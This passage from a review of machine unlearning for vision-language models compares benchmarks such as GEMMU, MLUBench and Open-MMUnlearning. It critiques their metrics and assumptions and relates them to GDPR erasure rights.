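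The table shows the average of GEMMU's six test scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The tests ask for multiple-choice, fill-in and free answers, each with a picture and in text alone. Chew and colleagues rank methods by the retained score minus the forgotten score.

| Method | LLaVA, forgotten | LLaVA, retained | Qwen, forgotten | Qwen, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60.6 | 56.8 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
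| Gradient difference | 1.7 | 62.6 | 7.6 | 61.2 |
| SCRUB | 36.6 | 67.8 | 16.4 | 75.4 |
| Refusal training | 36.6 | 71.0 | 35.8 | 67.2 |
| KL minimisation | 23.6 | 57.6 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 69.4 |
| MANU | 42.0 | 46.2 | 33.8 | 55.4 |
| LLMU | 38.9 | 40.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.2 | 36.3 | 36.5 | 35.9 |
| NPO | 44.1 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 34.5 |

Gradient difference, one of the oldest methods, ranks first on LLaVA and second on Qwen, behind SCRUB, although the newer MANU had beaten it on MLLMU-Bench. Its lead on LLaVA overstates its performance. The average on retained concepts rose above the original model's because the method trains on those concepts, so LLaVA learned answers it couldn't give before. But accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained pictures fell from 72.3 to 48.5 per cent. A company that used the method would have a model that no longer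 recognised many things nobody had asked to have removed.

The search for settings may also have stopped at too low a learning rate. On Qwen, six of the eight methods with a learning rate did best at the highest one tried. KL minimisation, which barely changed Qwen, was tried there only up to $2\times10^{-5}$, although it needed $5\times10^{-5}$ on LLaVA. Its low rank on Qwen could also be due to the settings.

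### Must forgetting real knowledge do damage?

Chew and colleagues also argue mathematically that real knowledge is harder to remove. Let $s_t(\theta)$ measure how well a model with weights $\theta$ knows the target, and $s_h(\theta)$ how well it knows the concepts it should keep. Forgetting succeeds when $s_t$ falls to a threshold $\tau$. The original model has weights $\theta_0$, so $s_t$ must fall by $\gamma = s_t(\theta_0) - \tau$.

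Proposition 1 has two parts. For planted knowledge, a solution with no retention cost exists, because one can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For pre-trained knowledge, forgetting always costs something. Any successful unlearned model near $\theta_0$ has moved its weights by at least $d_{\min} = \gamma/K$, and its $s_h$ has fallen by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\, d_{\min}^{2} - \varepsilon_0\, d_{\min},$$

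which is positive. The constants $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ come from the assumptions behind the result.

The claim about planted knowledge is trivially true, since a model that has never seen the facts doesn't know them. It also applies to few of the benchmarks that plant knowledge. MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR require the model to keep other invented people whom it learned in the same fine-tuning, and restoring the model from before that fine-tuning would erase them as well. Even when a ready-made solution exists, an unlearning method may not find it. In PEBench, every method made the model forget most of the invented people it should have kept.

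The bound for pre-trained knowledge rests on three assumptions about the weights near $\theta_0$:

- **Limited sensitivity.** Moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes $s_t$ by at most $Kd$. A drop of $\gamma$ therefore needs a move of at least $\gamma/K$.
- **Little room for improvement.** The gradient of $s_h$ at $\theta_0$ is no larger than $\varepsilon_0$, so a small move can improve the retained knowledge only slightly.
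- **A penalty in every direction.** Any move of length $d$ leaves $s_h$ at least $\mu d^2/2$ below what the gradient alone would predict.

Together, the last two imply that a move of length $d$ causes a loss of at least $\mu d^2/2 - \varepsilon_0 d$. Substituting the shortest possible move, $d = \gamma/K$, gives the bound. The bound is positive if $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/(2K)$, which the researchers also assume. For example, if $\gamma = 1$, $K = 2$, $\mu = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.05$, the weights must move by at least 0.5 and the loss is at least $0.1 - 0.025 = 0.075$.

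The first two assumptions are reasonable for a well-trained model and a small neighbourhood. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third, which comes close to assuming it. The third assumption is that moving the weights in any direction hurts retained knowledge. Large models have billions of weights and almost certainly have many directions that do no such harm. Some leave the output exactly unchanged. In a transformer, for example, one can double certain weight matrices and halve the ones they feed into. If retained performance is already at its peak, so that $\varepsilon_0 = 0$, the assumption rules out such changes, even though they are plainly possible.

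The proposition doesn't show whether any of the harmless directions also removes the target. If the target shares its weights with everything around it, there may be no such direction. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and their result conditional. The case that real knowledge is harder to remove without harm therefore has to rest on experiments.

### Famous people and invented ones

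In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) ran two unlearning tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B. In one, they trained the model on 100 invented people from MLLMU-Bench, then tried to make it forget 50 of them. In the other, they picked 45 of the benchmark's celebrities whom the model already knew well and tried to make it forget 20. They used gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO.

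All three methods lowered accuracy on the targets in both tests. Forgetting the invented people also lowered the model's MMBench score by at most about 10 per cent, while forgetting the celebrities lowered it by more than 90 per cent. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that the second drop was larger because the original training had linked the celebrities to many other things.

A difference that large may have another cause. The paper says that the tests on invented people used LoRA but doesn't say whether the celebrity test did. If the researchers updated all the weights in that test, they could have damaged the model far more. Later results also suggest that the collapse is avoidable. In PPU-Bench's selective setting, gradient difference removed about half the sensitive answers about real public figures and only modestly reduced general picture understanding.

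Making a model forget invented people also damaged its answers about the people it was meant to remember. In one run with gradient ascent, accuracy on picture questions fell from 78.0 to 9.6 per cent for the people to forget and from 70.0 to 14.8 per cent for the people to keep, while the MMBench score barely changed.

### One request after another

Removal requests reach a company over time, so it can't handle them all at once. Kawakami and colleagues split the 50 invented people into five groups of ten and had the model forget one group at a time. By the fifth round, the model had lost almost all its accuracy on retained people and on MMBench, although forgetting the same 50 people at once had left its MMBench accuracy largely intact.

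*MLUBench* (ICML 2026) extends this to pre-trained knowledge. Its 127 entities fall into nine classes, including animals, planets, buildings, companies, films and people. The researchers kept only questions that two LLaVA models answered correctly, then divided the entities into four successive removal requests, each with its own retain set. The table shows LLaVA-1.6-7B's scores for the first request, measured right after that request and again after all four. Scores range from 0 to 1.

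| Method | Refusal score, after request 1 | Refusal score, after request 4 | Retained answers, after request 1 | Retained answers, after request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| KL minimisation | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| LUMoE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The refusal score could fall without the model recovering the forgotten information, because GPT-4o gave full marks only for a clean refusal and zero for a correct answer, a wrong answer or gibberish. By the end, the model was producing gibberish. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was zero after four rounds of gradient ascent, gradient difference or KL minimisation. Reordering the requests and splitting them into five gave much the same result, as did updating only the language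 model or only the visual parts.

Most of the damage to retained answers came with the first request, before the effects of several requests could accumulate. That request was to forget dogs, cats, other common animals, the Moon and several planets. Carrying it out with gradient difference lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score on plants, the retain set for that request, from 0.95 to 0.32, but its score on television series only from 0.98 to 0.83. Companies won't receive requests like this one, and a request about one person might do less harm.

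Training on refusals avoids the gibberish but causes a different problem that builds up over repeated requests. In a version of the experiment that used only refusals, the model declined more and more of the questions it should have answered, and the retained score for the first request fell from 0.51 to 0.27. Jin, Han and Kim (2026), in *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?*, attribute this to false associations that form as repeated updates distort the model's shared representations, so that harmless pairs of images and questions also trigger refusals. Their method breaks each target into visual and textual concepts and sends a query to a small refusal module only if the concepts match.

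LUMoE, the method that did best on *MLUBench*, also leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds a separate set of weights for each request, trained to refuse, and a second vision-language model identifies the subject of each incoming question and activates the matching set. The information therefore stays in the original model, behind a filter. The system also has to keep a list of the names to forget and a second model that can recognise those people by sight, which is awkward when they have asked to be forgotten.

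### What each benchmark captures

The table covers benchmarks for models that answer questions. "Unseen examples" means pictures or wordings that the researchers didn't use for unlearning.

| Benchmark | Knowledge from original training | Model knew the target | Unseen examples | Successive requests | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench | No | Doubtful | Both, for forgotten people only | No | No |
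| FIUBench | No | Doubtful | Wordings | No | Yes |
| CLEAR | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| PEBench | No | Yes | Pictures, for the forget set only | No | Yes |
| ReMem | No | Yes | Both | No | No |
| UNLINK-VL | Yes | Yes | Both | No | No |
| PULSE | In one test | Yes, for celebrities | No | Yes, for invented people | No |
| *MLUBench* | Yes | Yes | Wordings, for LUMoE only | Yes | No |
| GEMMU | Yes | Yes | Both, for forgotten and retained concepts | No | No |

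GEMMU and UNLINK-VL come closest to a single request to remove something real, while MLUBench comes closest to the requests a company would handle over time. None of the three can show what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on the target.

The tests also share a bias towards famous targets. Researchers choose celebrities and landmarks, which appear thousands of times in the training data, to be sure that the model knows them. A private pharmacist might appear in five documents. Although she is real, she may be as loosely connected to the model's other knowledge as an invented person. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) describes training language models from scratch on biographies that occur at different frequencies, then unlearning common and rare people separately. The same design with photographs would show whether results for Taylor Swift also apply to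 the pharmacist.

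## Why did the research split into these tasks?

The research split partly because people want different things removed from models, and partly because researchers couldn't retrain a large model and had to improvise. They borrowed existing designs from text-only research, and had to justify each new benchmark by pointing to a fault in earlier ones.

The meaning of unlearning had begun to widen before researchers applied it to vision-language models. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), researchers from about 2016 saw unlearning as a way to comply with European privacy law by removing the influence of particular training data. Most of that work concerned models with a fixed set of outputs, such as "dog" or "cat". Generative models can produce almost anything, so researchers also began using unlearning to control their outputs. Bogen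 and colleagues call the original goal removal and the newer one suppression. They counted 810 preprints on unlearning up to 4 December 2024, 428 of them from that year. Only 106 mentioned the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts, though others may do so in the text.

### Who is asking?

The papers' stated motives largely follow the different aims of private people, rights holders and companies' safety teams. MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR, FIUBench and S-MLLMUn Bench all appeal to the right to be forgotten. *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* is about copyright holders. In SafeEraser, Chen and colleagues turned to safety because most earlier unlearning work on vision-language models had concentrated on privacy.

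These requests also raise different legal and practical questions. As Bogen and colleagues explain, a US court hearing a copyright case asks whether an output is "substantially similar" in expression to the protected work, which no formula can decide, and a parody may be lawful even if it is similar. A person who never agreed to the use of her data may object to the training itself, whatever the model later outputs. For safety requests, someone could use school chemistry to derive formulas for toxic molecules, but removing all of it from a model would be far too broad.

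Who requests the unlearning explains the broad division into privacy, copyright and safety. It doesn't explain why the four privacy benchmarks remove different things, since they share a motive. Zeng and colleagues even gave the name "benign memory forgetting" to their version, which protects the model's understanding of images.

Some tests also fit their stated motive poorly. In PEBench, Xu and colleagues justify removing events as a way to remove harmful or illegal content, such as scenes from fake news, but their events include marathons and museum visits. In *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, Liu and colleagues test their method on hateful memes and memes about Covid, yet they present it as useful for privacy protection, deletion requests and model correction. They do acknowledge that the target might still be recoverable with stronger prompts or in new contexts.

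### Designs copied from text

Text-only research had already split the same way, so researchers working on vision-language models had a design to copy for each task. TOFU used invented authors to study privacy, a 2023 project tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, and the WMDP benchmark tested hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions.

CLEAR copied most directly, with Dontsov and colleagues reusing TOFU's 200 author biographies, its forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the authors, and much of its scoring. They looked for a suitable face for each author among 2,000 generated ones, matching the age, gender and ethnicity in the biographies. The people in the biographies were older than the faces, so the researchers had to age the faces with image-editing software. Chen and colleagues based SafeEraser's forget and retain sets on TOFU and FIUBench, although harmful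 knowledge isn't a list of people that can be divided in two. For MLLMU-Bench, Liu and colleagues adapted unlearning methods from text-only models because there was so little work on unlearning in models that process images.

This inheritance explains two odd features of the privacy benchmarks. They remove a percentage of an invented population, although a real removal request usually comes from one person. They also draw the retain set from the rest of that population rather than from other facts about the target.

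However, researchers didn't copy everything. TOFU compares the unlearned model with a reference model. Dontsov and colleagues kept that comparison, but Liu and colleagues left it out of MLLMU-Bench. By their own description, Liu and colleagues had a suitable model, fine-tuned only on the retain set, but they used it in their version of NPO and not to judge the results. Yoon and colleagues point out that several text-only papers also use TOFU without its reference model.

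Copying from TOFU also doesn't explain the whole split, because Single Image Unlearning started with real people and cartoon characters, and UnLOK-VQA adapted an existing set of questions about images.

### Substitutes for missing data

Liu and colleagues call retraining without the unwanted data "computationally prohibitive". Some methods remove data exactly with less computation, but Bogen and colleagues explain that they usually work only if the developer trained the original model in a special way. Developers cannot apply them afterwards to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

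Research groups worked around this in different ways. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a "goal model" on invented people and scenes, Chen and colleagues used LLaVA's harmful answers, and UNLINK-VL used passages that the models wrote.

Each group's choice of substitute limited what it could count as success. Usually, only planted knowledge allows a comparison with a reference model, so groups that work with real knowledge check whether the model stops giving the answer. Two groups can therefore start with the same privacy request and end up with different definitions of forgetting. This probably explains more of the disagreement over scoring than differences in what people want.

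### A fault in every predecessor

In their introductions, researchers justified each new benchmark by pointing to gaps in earlier work. Liu and colleagues criticised earlier work by Chakraborty and colleagues for concentrating on text. Dontsov and colleagues criticised the same work for using safety datasets, which they say confuses suppressing harmful outputs with removing specific knowledge. Chen and colleagues then called themselves the first to explore unlearning for the safety of vision-language models, although Chakraborty's team had already used it to reduce harmful answers from LLaVA.

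Xu and colleagues counted only two earlier benchmarks, MMUBench and CLEAR, and faulted both for testing entities in isolation. MLLMU-Bench and FIUBench had also appeared by the end of 2024. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues cited six earlier benchmarks and objected that they mostly test separate facts about a person, not whether someone can still identify or reconstruct that person. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues cited at least eight benchmarks for multimodal unlearning, including ICUBench, which tests continual unlearning requests.

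Many of the faults were real, as the results on group photos and indirect questions show. But researchers usually responded by building a new dataset with its own people, scores and models, when adding the missing questions to an existing one might have been enough. Lin and colleagues came closer to that by rebuilding MLLMU-Bench's profiles.

Loose citation has made the split harder to see. Chen and colleagues cite the paper by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues among studies showing that unlearning can "precisely forget harmful knowledge", but that paper argues that targeted removal is often infeasible in generative models and that suppression is always imperfect.

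### What does the right to erasure cover?

The law behind the privacy benchmarks covers more than most of them test, but it also has limits that they don't reflect. Article 4 of the GDPR (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Identification can be indirect, for example through a location, an identification number or details of someone's social identity. Facial images count as biometric data when technical processing makes it possible to identify someone from them.

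This definition doesn't separate a person's face from the facts about her, or picture questions from text questions. Ilka Brandner's address is personal data whether a user gets it by typing her name or by uploading her photo. MMUnlearner deliberately preserves the model's answer to the text question, and FIUBench doesn't include that question. MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR cover both picture and text questions. IDUnlearn-Bench comes closest to the legal definition, because Sun and colleagues based its design on Articles 4, 9 and 17 and test whether indirect clues still identify the person.

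The right also applies only on certain grounds. Article 17 covers cases such as when the data are no longer needed or were processed unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis for processing. It makes exceptions for freedom of expression and information, public health, archiving, research and legal claims. The privacy benchmarks treat requests as valid without checking these conditions. This matters most for tests on politicians and celebrities, whose requests would probably fall under the exception for free expression more often than a private individual's would.

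Article 17 gives no one a right to have copyrighted characters or bomb-making instructions removed. Even for personal data, other remedies exist beside erasure:

| Legal remedy | What it requires | Closest task for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correct inaccurate personal data | Replacing a false rumour with the truth |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Erase the personal data | Dataset-defined deletion |
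| Restriction (Article 18) | Keep the data but limit their use | Suppressing answers |
| Removal from search results (2019 court ruling) | Stop showing certain links in searches for a person's name | Suppressing answers to questions that give the name |

The ruling in the last row came from the Court of Justice of the European Union in a case about Google. According to Bogen and colleagues, the court required Google to remove links from the EU versions of its search engine, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. People often call this requirement the right to be forgotten too, so a researcher who cites that right could mean either deleting data or hiding it.

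Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 17 applies to trained models. It mentions personal data and links to or copies of that data, but not models. Bogen and colleagues report that machine learning researchers often assume it covers both the training data and the model, and describe the question as "still very much up for debate". Sun and colleagues therefore conclude too early that conventional unlearning does not fulfill the rights to erasure and deletion. A benchmark can show that a model still identifies someone, but regulators and courts decide whether that breaks the law.

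Even if the right applies to models, someone must decide which data to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete a person's images should cover only pictures of that person alone, also family photos, or even every picture with the person in the background. The article itself doesn't mention such cases.

### Should most of this have another name?

In a position paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Yoon and colleagues propose reserving "unlearning" for dataset-defined deletion and sorting other methods by what they are meant to do, though they accept that the categories overlap. The table uses their categories and includes some methods for vision-language models that fit the descriptions.

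| Proposed name | What the method does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Makes the unwanted answer less likely | Gradient ascent, NPO |
| Obfuscation | Makes the model confused or uninformative about the target | RMU, maximum entropy |
| Editing | Replaces the old answer with another | Single Image Unlearning, which teaches an invented name |
| Refusal | Trains the model to decline | Refusal training |
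| Inference-time intervention | Controls the model as it runs and leaves its original weights alone | CLRP, LUMoE |

They argue first that deletion and other goals have different standards of success. Deletion is judged against the reference model, which is determined by the choice of data to delete. For other goals, someone has to write a rule for what counts as success. If a model must not help with bombs, that person has to decide whether it may still explain the relevant chemistry. If it must forget that Paris is the capital of France, they have to decide whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

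They argue that using one word for both kinds of goal distorts the tests. Most benchmarks count a failure to give the old answer as forgetting, which favours methods designed to block answers. Researchers then improve those methods further because they score well. A model that matched the reference, including its lucky guesses, might score worse.

Training data can also teach a model general skills and behaviours as well as specific answers. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. After a demand to unlearn the solutions, the model could refuse those problems but keep the skill. Yoon and colleagues say this isn't unlearning, because if a model trained without the solutions would lack the skill, the unlearned model must lose it too, however useful it is. They make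 a similar point about poisoned data, which someone has planted to make a model misbehave. Unlearning should then remove the bad behaviour, but a 2025 study they cite found that existing methods often failed to do so.

Yoon and colleagues respond to five objections, with mixed success.

**Removal under a policy is also unlearning.** Yoon and colleagues agree that such work is valuable, but say that its scope is a subjective choice, whereas deletion has an objective basis in a precisely specified forget set. Deletion does have a clearer standard of success once somebody has specified the set. But they make the request itself sound clearer than it usually is, because the choice of set can be just as subjective, as the family photos show. Bogen and colleagues say that drawing this boundary involves "difficult, if not arbitrary, trade-offs".

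When the only goal is to prevent disclosure, Yoon and colleagues accept that it is enough for the model not to answer. They consider this insufficient when the data's influence must be removed or the information must stay hidden after further training. Their objection is well supported, since even slight retraining or compressing a model's weights can bring supposedly forgotten information back. But many people care mostly about disclosure. Someone who worries about strangers finding her address mainly needs the model not to give it out, even to users who try hard to get it.

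Yoon and colleagues answer the objection that nobody can retrain a large model by arguing that a goal stays the same even if it is hard to reach. They say researchers should use the best available stand-in, such as a smaller retrained model or a saved version from before the model saw the data, or else state that they are pursuing another goal. This is hard to fault as a rule for honest claims, but it is less helpful in practice for facts from the original training, which may be scattered through the whole training run. Yoon and colleagues also don't explain how close a stand-in has to be for its results to be meaningful.

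**A retrained model is the wrong reference.** A model retrained without the chosen data may invent an answer, or it may still answer correctly because the fact appears elsewhere in the training data. Yoon and colleagues reply that both outcomes are acceptable because unlearning is only meant to remove the influence of the chosen data. Their reply is consistent, but it means that the person who asked for unlearning may notice no difference even when it succeeds.

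Researchers could keep the word "unlearning" and qualify it, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, as long as each qualifier comes with a matching standard of evidence. That concession makes the name much less contentious. Bogen and colleagues already use "unlearning" loosely for both removal and suppression while distinguishing between the two, even though they think suppression has more in common with alignment, the training that shapes a model's behaviour. Qualifiers seem more likely to catch on than a ban, because so many papers already use the word broadly.

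### When someone wants silence

The fourth objection matters most to a person making a request. Suppose Ilka Brandner has her pharmacy's old staff pages removed from the training data, and the developer retrains the model perfectly. A local newspaper's article about the pharmacy, still in the training data, also says that she lives in Graz. When asked where she lives, the new model answers "Graz", but by the classical definition the unlearning has succeeded.

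Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its data therefore included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it could still draw something very like him because the data included people's own photos from places such as Disney World.

Brandner could ask the developer to remove the newspaper article too, but the developer would have to find every other source, and the newspaper may have the right to publish the article. Even removing every source might not be enough. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has no data about a person but has learned from many similar people. If a user supplies that person's address and some demographic details, the model may correctly infer something private, such as their health. A user can also paste the deleted information into a question and ask the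 model to use it.

If Brandner wants the model to say nothing about her, she therefore needs suppression, whether or not the developer also deletes her data. But to build a filter, the developer has to know what to block. Facebook once faced the same difficulty with intimate images shared without consent, and asked the victims to upload the pictures so that it could recognise and remove copies. Bogen and colleagues think courts or regulators might accept a company's best efforts both to remove specific data from the model and to suppress related information in its answers.

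### Which differences are real?

Removing the influence of data and preventing an answer serve different purposes. A photographer who never agreed to the use of his pictures may want their influence gone even if the model never reproduces one. Someone hiding from a stalker wants their address withheld and may not care how. A method can satisfy either person without satisfying the other.

Unlearning also serves different purposes for harmful, private and false content, because each calls for different behaviour after removal. Researchers also have to choose between removing everything about a person and removing only one fact.

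The dispute over whether to remove only recognition of a person's face or also the facts about them is partly about purpose. Someone might reasonably want to be unrecognisable in street photos and still easy to look up by name, so removing only visual recognition makes sense as one possible request. Huo and colleagues offer it as a general definition, on the grounds that developers add image components to a finished language model. That reasoning doesn't apply to native models, which learn from images and text together. Even for other models, how the model is built is a weak reason to choose a definition.

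Other differences come from the research methods, not from anything a person, a rights holder or a safety team asked for. FIUBench has no text-only questions because of a division between research fields, which doesn't matter to someone whose address the model could reveal. Whether researchers plant the facts, remove 5 per cent of a population or aim for a score of zero depends mostly on which earlier design they copied and what they had the resources to train.

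Several of these tasks are tests that should apply to any request to forget a person. If Brandner asks a model to forget her face, she presumably wants this to work in new photos and group photos, not only in the portrait she supplied. The developer also needs the model to keep naming her colleagues and describing what people are wearing. Researchers have studied these requirements in separate benchmarks.

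## Can results from different unlearning tasks be compared?

Results from different unlearning tasks can't yet be compared, and often neither can results from the same task. Each benchmark has its own questions, scores and definition of success, and Sarwar and colleagues warn that results are "highly sensitive to model choice, dataset construction, and deletion order". The most serious attempt to make results comparable is Open-MMUnlearning, a software framework that Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. It puts five benchmarks, eight models and twelve unlearning methods behind shared interfaces, so a researcher can swap one benchmark, model or method without changing the rest of the experiment.

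Three of the benchmarks concern privacy (MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR and FIUBench), one concerns safety (SafeEraser) and one concerns copyright (CoVUBench). But the published comparison covers ten of the methods on MLLMU-Bench alone, where the task is to forget 10 per cent of the invented people, so the shared toolkit has not yet produced a comparison across tasks.

Running all five benchmarks wouldn't be enough to make results comparable across tasks. The framework keeps each benchmark's own measures, such as the rate of harmful answers for SafeEraser and missing key words for CoVUBench, and there is no way to convert one measure into another. Ding and colleagues tested CUSE on both MLLMU-Bench and CoVUBench. Those results can show whether the method copes with both invented people and invented characters, but not whether it forgot the people better than the characters.

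### Ten methods on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues give each model three scores from 0 to 1 and average them. The first, forget quality, is itself an average of five numbers:

$$\text{FQ} = \tfrac{1}{5}\big[F + T + (1-p) + (1-D_{\text{KS}}) + (1-D_{\text{JS}})\big].$$

$F$ rises as the model incorrectly answers more multiple-choice, fill-in and free-answer questions about the forgotten people. $T$ compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers, and $p$ is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. The last two terms measure how far the model's pattern of scores is from the reference model's.

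Half of the utility score comes from questions about retained people and celebrities, and half from seven general picture tests. The robustness score averages the results of three kinds of attack. The first kind changes the model, for example by storing its weights at lower precision or retraining it on related data. The second changes the question or the picture, and the third uses the model's probabilities to guess whether it was trained on an example.

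| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Reference model | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 |
| RMU | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.632 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.632 |
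| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 |
| MANU | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 | 0.627 |
| KL minimisation | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.767 | 0.617 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 |

MIP-Editor looks for chains of neurons that carry the target information through the layers, blocks them, then retrains only those neurons with an objective like RMU's. UNDIAL takes the original model's output, lowers the score of each correct word, and trains the model to copy the result.

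Gradient difference and MIP-Editor tie for first place at 0.647, only 0.025 above a model that has unlearned nothing. Three methods score lower than that unchanged model. Three others score higher than the reference model, which is the model that deletion is supposed to produce, so the score doesn't measure how close a method comes to deletion.

The range is so narrow partly because the model had learned little about the people before unlearning. At that point it correctly answered 13.5 per cent of the fill-in picture questions about them, and the reference model answered 12.5 per cent. If there were 96 questions, which would fit these percentages, the difference is one answer. On the held-out multiple-choice questions, the reference model did better, answering 40.4 per cent correctly against the model's 27.4 per cent. The model had learned something, since it gave the correct answers a probability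 of 0.499, compared with 0.254 from the reference model. But this experiment would fail both conditions of the validity gate that Khan and colleagues proposed.

### What the average hides

Gradient ascent is the clearest example of the problem. It damaged the model so badly that the model scored zero on six of the seven general tests. A model this damaged gets every question about the forgotten people wrong, even under attack, so gradient ascent came second on forget quality and first on robustness. Its overall score was 0.574, only 0.048 below that of the untouched model, which works normally.

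The two winners also look less impressive when their scores are broken down. After gradient difference, accuracy on multiple-choice picture questions about the retained invented people fell from 36.7 to 0.9 per cent, far below what guessing would give. The model still scored 76 per cent on MMBench, another multiple-choice test, so the failure seems confined to questions like those in the forget set. Its fill-in accuracy on the retained people rose, which, together with the general tests, kept its utility at 0.400. That figure alone doesn't show that the model had stopped giving usable answers to multiple-choice questions about people it was supposed to remember.

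MIP-Editor has the opposite weakness. Its accuracy on the forget set rose slightly, from 13.5 to 14.6 per cent on fill-in questions and from 38.8 to 40.8 per cent on multiple choice, so someone asking the model questions would barely notice that it had unlearned anything. $F$, calculated from the published figures, is 0.77, against 0.78 before unlearning. All of MIP-Editor's gain in forget quality therefore came from the four terms based on probabilities, and about half of it from $D_{\text{KS}}$ alone.

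The robustness score is also flawed. It should show how well forgotten facts resist recovery, but the model that had forgotten nothing scored 0.759, almost the same as gradient difference at 0.760. Most of the score depends on how many questions a model fails after an attack, and the model that had forgotten nothing already failed most of them before the attack. The score also includes a test that trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to look for traces of the target. Chen and colleagues left that test out of their study of metrics because it barely distinguished the untouched model from the reference, but it still counts towards the methods' robustness scores.

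Other reasonable ways of combining the scores would change the winner. A harmonic mean drops sharply when any one part scores very low, and Chen and colleagues use it themselves to combine scores in their metric study. Applied to the three columns here, it puts MIP-Editor alone in first place at 0.61 and moves gradient difference down to fifth at 0.59.

*μ²-Bench* (2026), a text benchmark for unlearning in several languages, compares methods without averaging. It tunes each method so that the model keeps 90 per cent of its original score on retained facts, and then compares forgetting. A similar cut-off on utility here would exclude gradient ascent and SMFA. Of the remaining eight methods, gradient difference forgets most and MIP-Editor comes fifth. This calculation is rough, because nobody retuned the methods to meet the cut-off. Still, each of the joint winners falls to fifth under one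 of these rules.

Averages over groups of methods are just as fragile. Chen and colleagues report that the six general methods, most of them borrowed from text-only work, averaged 0.623 overall, slightly above the 0.613 for the four designed for vision-language models. But one method in each group collapsed. Without those two, gradient ascent and SMFA, the order reverses, with the general methods averaging 0.633 and the vision-language methods 0.635.

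Tuning adds further uncertainty. Chen and colleagues trained 150 configurations and kept the one with the best mean of forget quality and utility for each method, using the same questions for selection and for the reported results. They warn that this may make the results optimistic. It probably also favours some methods over others, because MIP-Editor had 27 configurations to choose from, while gradient difference had nine and MANU had three. Selecting configurations on the reported questions is common. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), another multilingual study, does the same and cites two text benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, as precedents.

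Some of the tests are also small. Scores on five of the seven general tests are all even percentages, which would fit samples of 50 questions. With 50 questions, one answer changes a score by two percentage points, so a difference of 0.01 in utility between two methods means very little.

### Why did SMFA collapse here?

SMFA has the lowest overall score of the ten methods in Open-MMUnlearning, but Zeng and colleagues found that it gave the best balance on their own S-MLLMUn Bench. Gradient difference ties for first in Open-MMUnlearning, but in all six of Zeng's main tests it left the model unable to describe the pictures, with grades below 0.4 out of 10. According to 王, the area chair at the conference that accepted Zeng's paper called S-MLLMUn Bench the paper's main contribution because it measures forgetting and retained ability together. Open-MMUnlearning also measures both, yet the two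 benchmarks produced almost opposite rankings.

SMFA's low utility comes almost entirely from the general tests, where the model scored 6 per cent on ScienceQA and zero on the other six. On MLLMU-Bench's own questions about people to keep, it did nearly as well as before unlearning. Several differences between the two studies could be responsible:

- **What counts as utility.** Zeng and colleagues tested vision with questions about the pictures in their own profiles. They didn't run general benchmarks such as MMBench, so they would have missed a failure that appears only there.
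- **Refusals.** SMFA trains the model to refuse. If it learned to refuse unfamiliar kinds of question, it would score zero on the general tests. Zeng's measure of whether answers are coherent gives a clear refusal 9 or 10 out of 10.
- **The base model.** Zeng and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which Open-MMUnlearning doesn't include, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
- **Retained data.** They allowed each method only as many retained examples as there were examples to forget. SMFA was built for that restriction. Gradient difference relies on retained examples to offset its gradient ascent, so it suffers when they are scarce.
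- **Settings or a fault in the code.** The selected version of SMFA has a mean of 0.43 for forget quality and utility. Leaving the model untouched would have given 0.55, so none of the nine configurations worked by the researchers' own criterion.

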